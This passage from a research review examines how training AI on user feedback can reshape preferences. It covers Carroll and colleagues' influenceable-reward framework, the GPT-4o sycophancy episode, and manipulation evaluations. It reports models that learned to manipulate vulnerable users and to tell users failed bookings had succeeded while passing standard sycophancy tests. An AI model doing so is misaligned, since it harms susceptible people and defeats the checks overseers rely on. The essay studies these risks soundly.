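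The messages show what people asked about, which is a poor guide to what they believed. A person who stops asking about religion may hold the same religious views as before. Diversity might also have fallen because a new version attracted different tasks or refused some questions, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain of the cause. Even if the new versions did narrow people's thinking, a loop would also require that they had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, which the data cannot show.

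The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports a study in which chatbots offered a narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) adds that answers from the 27 systems in the study had become more varied over three years, though the most varied was still almost 19% behind web search. If a feedback loop is narrowing what AI tells people, other changes have so far outweighed it.

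### Belief offloading

The loop would be stronger if people let AI settle what they believe. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading and set three conditions for it:

1. The person adopts the belief partly because of what the AI said.
2. The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief lasts and guides the person in other situations.

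In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there and comes to see herself as part of a "posh" group, although the cheaper ALDI would have suited her views better. If she had asked the chatbot to compare prices and then chosen for herself, she would have delegated only the search.

Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions in their definition, but later allow that the first two may be enough. The difference matters when counting cases, because beliefs that last are much harder to detect.

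Everyone relies on others for most of what they know, so it is unclear how relying on an AI differs from trusting a doctor. Guingrich and colleagues argue that a human source passes on a belief held elsewhere, whereas an AI generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have done alone. This distinction is unconvincing because a doctor also interprets symptoms in ways a patient could not.

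Their point about scale is stronger. A second opinion can expose a doctor's error because doctors make different mistakes, but millions of people consult the same few chatbots. Asking a different chatbot may not help much. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes a study in which 22 models from various companies gave very similar answers on creativity tests.

Beliefs that people offload to AI might also reach people who don't use it. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, argue that habits people form with language models spread through their dealings with others. Guingrich and colleagues add that a minority of users could be enough to shift a group. Neither paper presents new data to support these arguments.

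Researchers would need more than a growing similarity in what people write to show belief offloading at scale. They could randomly vary a chatbot's answers to a question that has no settled answer, then check months later whether users' beliefs and actions still followed the answer they received. They would also need to survey users' friends and check whether an update to a popular model moved many people's beliefs in the same direction. The 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues meet part of this standard because they measured opinions and donations again months later, but they did not study whether participants' new opinions spread to other people.

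## What follows for training AI on human preferences

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes current training methods as optimising an AI's behaviour against "a fixed (if fuzzy) human target". The month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI suggests that the AI itself can change this target.

Preferences also change without AI. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that they shift with age, hunger, scarcity and even the wording of a question. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, though the odds are the same. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by measuring everyone's true preferences once. A later version of the paper (2026) adds that if developers judge a system only by how well it satisfies expressed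 preferences, they can't tell whether it respects people's wishes or has shaped them.

### When the AI can change who does the rating

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an AI takes actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each result. The AI's goal is the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues also let the AI's actions change a person's cognitive state, written as θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

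Someone must then decide which version of the person scores the AI. Suppose a man wants to spend his evenings with friends and asks an AI to help him plan them. The AI could help, or it could encourage him to stay in and talk to it. The scores in this example are invented.

| What the AI does | First month | Second month | Total by the preferences he holds at each time | Total by his original preferences |
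|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps him see his friends | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Encourages him to stay in | 4 | 10 by his new preferences, 3 by his original ones | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

If he stays in, he is disappointed in the first month, but by the second he has come to prefer the AI's company. An AI that maximises his ratings as he gives them would learn to change his preferences, because that scores 14 rather than 12. An AI that maximises the score based on his original preferences would help him see his friends.

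The original preferences seem the better guide here, but less so in a different story with the same numbers. Suppose he wants to watch television every evening, and the AI persuades him to join a choir. He finds the first month awkward and loves the second, which he would have scored 3 before he joined. Most people would probably say the AI did him a favour. Carroll and colleagues likewise say of their own examples that a new story can reverse people's intuitions while the mathematics stays the same. The scores alone may therefore not show which rule is right.

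Relying on people's original preferences can also trap them in the views they started with. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so an AI that maximises the ratings he gives at each time would convert him if it planned at least three steps ahead. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the AI learned his preferences, an AI that kept following those preferences would keep him that way, and would push him back if he changed his mind. Collecting new ratings might not help, because Bob would ask to stay as he was. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern that personalised assistants fail to allow for change because they aim at the user's current preferences.

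Whether the AI has an incentive to change the man in the first example also depends on how far ahead it plans. If it considered only one month, it would help him see his friends, because 6 is more than 4. Changing him scores higher only over two months or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the changed person would give higher average scores than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that maximises ratings at each time will have an incentive to change them, provided it plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead can cause a different problem. A recommender that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust its recommendations less later.

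Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found a weakness in each.

| What the AI should maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Scores by the preferences held at each time | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Scores by the preferences held at the end | Ignores any objection the person had before changing |
| Scores by the original preferences | Can lock people into them |
| Scores by the preferences people would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still reward harmful influence |
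| Scores at each time, without altering how preferences would have developed | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| The immediate score only | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Scores by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| An outcome that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as having no AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

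They suggest that ordinary human feedback training resembles the second rule, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. The resemblance is loose when paid raters judge single answers, since their preferences have little time to change while they read a few paragraphs. It is closer when the ratings come from users who have talked to the system for months.

The examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show that it often does. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows people's preferences and how they will change. This strengthens their conclusion, because it means better measurement would not remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends with changing wishes despite having no theory of how to do it.

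### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the model and rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

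Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence, because those users liked encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks, which made them more likely to try it. The researchers had set up these users to enjoy trying it and then rate later replies more highly.

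The smoking case is closest to Carroll and colleagues' model, because the AI earns better ratings by changing what the person does and feels. Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking case's set-up is unrealistic. In the booking case, the AI hid from users that they hadn't got what they wanted, but it didn't change what they wanted.

The researchers then made only some users susceptible, and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

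Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

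No real users took part, and companies combine clicks with other signals. Later work has supported parts of the result. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models trained to win over simulated social media audiences gained 7.5% more engagement but produced 188.6% more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used "Love" reactions from real users as a training reward. These reactions were correlated with users staying longer, but the researchers warn that a model trained on them alone would learn mainly to sound positive.

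Sharma and colleagues found a similar incentive in real feedback on Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more of this potential. The feedback can therefore reward such behaviour, but these findings don't show that any commercial model has learned to seek out vulnerable users.

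### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows how user feedback can pull a product away from its developer's stated aims. In training, OpenAI scored answers on several qualities, including whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. The update added users' clicks to these signals and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

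The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests the company used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company did not explicitly ask its expert testers to look for it. Some of those testers worried more about the model's tone and style.

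The small user trial that led OpenAI to release the update tested all the changes at once, so users may have liked something other than the flattery. That would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people did not prefer a chatbot that was more sycophantic than usual.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

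*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Days later, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before launches, let problems with a model's personality or reliability block a release even when user trials looked good, and invite some users to comment on new versions early.

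A written rule against sycophancy had not been enough to prevent it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec already had a section against it.

OpenAI has not shown that the update changed what users wanted, and a few days may have been too short for it to do so. The episode is better evidence that training on clicks rewards what people like in the moment. A lasting change in preferences would be harder to detect, because the people affected might see nothing to complain about.

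### Four responses and the objections to them

One response is to ask for feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) tested this by showing raters simulated consequences of an AI's advice before they judged it. Across three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The method is suited to catching mistakes that become obvious with time, though *RLHS* cautions that simple simulations may miss complicated chains of consequences.

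Feedback collected later is less useful when the AI has changed the person giving it. Sharma and colleagues found that people who had sent messages written by Claude often regretted them immediately, but most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them. If these people rated the AI later, they would mark it down for the messages but might reward it for the false beliefs. The man who now prefers the AI's company would also give it a 10. People's enjoyment of relationship-seeking AI partly wore off over four weeks while their sadness at parting from it grew, so the feedback could also depend on which of these feelings the developer asked about.

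Another response is to ask what people would approve of if they thought it over. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith accept forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while someone who wants to improve their skills may not want the AI to do everything.

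But people can reach different answers depending on whether they reflect before or after the AI has influenced them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The AI soothes her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly. She now approves of what it did, though she would have been horrified beforehand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that reflection works best when people change their minds because they have learned something. If their values have only drifted, the new ones are no better informed than the old.

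Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with norms for the AI's social role. On their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard personal choice, and lets people's values grow without manipulating them. It also considers other people, for example by discouraging an angry person from hurting someone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training already works partly this way, because paid raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it.

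This gives a developer grounds to reject flattery even when users like it. However, someone still has to write the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them, but people disagree about what a good assistant should do, and even more about what a good artificial companion should do. The norms also only partly answer the original question, because an assistant that supports only acceptable changes in values needs a way to recognise which changes are acceptable.

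The last response is to limit the AI's influence directly. Carroll and colleagues' strictest rule allows an action only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. In the choir example, this would probably rule out the invitation, because the man's original self would have objected. It would also hamper tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people. The rule is also hard to apply when a billion people already use AI, because it depends on what they would have wanted without it.

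A narrower limit would restrict only the methods of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. Such a limit would let an AI argue against a conspiracy theory but not frighten someone out of believing it. However, it could miss harmful influence that involves no obvious trick. For example, the AI in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle misled people with true examples that fit their guesses.

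According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A small shift in what millions of people want might never meet that condition.

### What developers promise and what they test

The largest developers now have written policies on influence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or to carry out targeted or large-scale manipulation. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour.

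Anthropic's constitution deals more directly with dependence. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also warns against paternalism and moralising, so a model that constantly told lonely users to call a friend would also violate it.

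These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, but the models do not always do so. Willison, a software developer, quotes an Anthropic study from 2026 in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance from Claude. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

In nine Google DeepMind studies, Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation by the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a question about public policy, finance or health with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In one condition the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read information cards that favoured one side,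 so the studies compared talking with an AI to reading, not to talking with a person.

The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed both what people believed and what they did, including with money. The results differed between countries and topics. Manipulating more often did not consistently make the model more successful, so a developer who only counted manipulative phrases in transcripts could misjudge its influence. The measure of success is also limited because it counts people who changed their minds for good reasons.

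An average over thousands of people could also miss a model that targets only a few vulnerable users. If a model moved 2% of its users by 20 points and did not affect the rest, the average would shift by only 0.4 points. To find such targeting, a developer could compare the model's replies to pairs of users who are identical except that one seems dependent or easily led. Williams and colleagues did this with their own model, which encouraged harmful behaviour only in the more vulnerable user.
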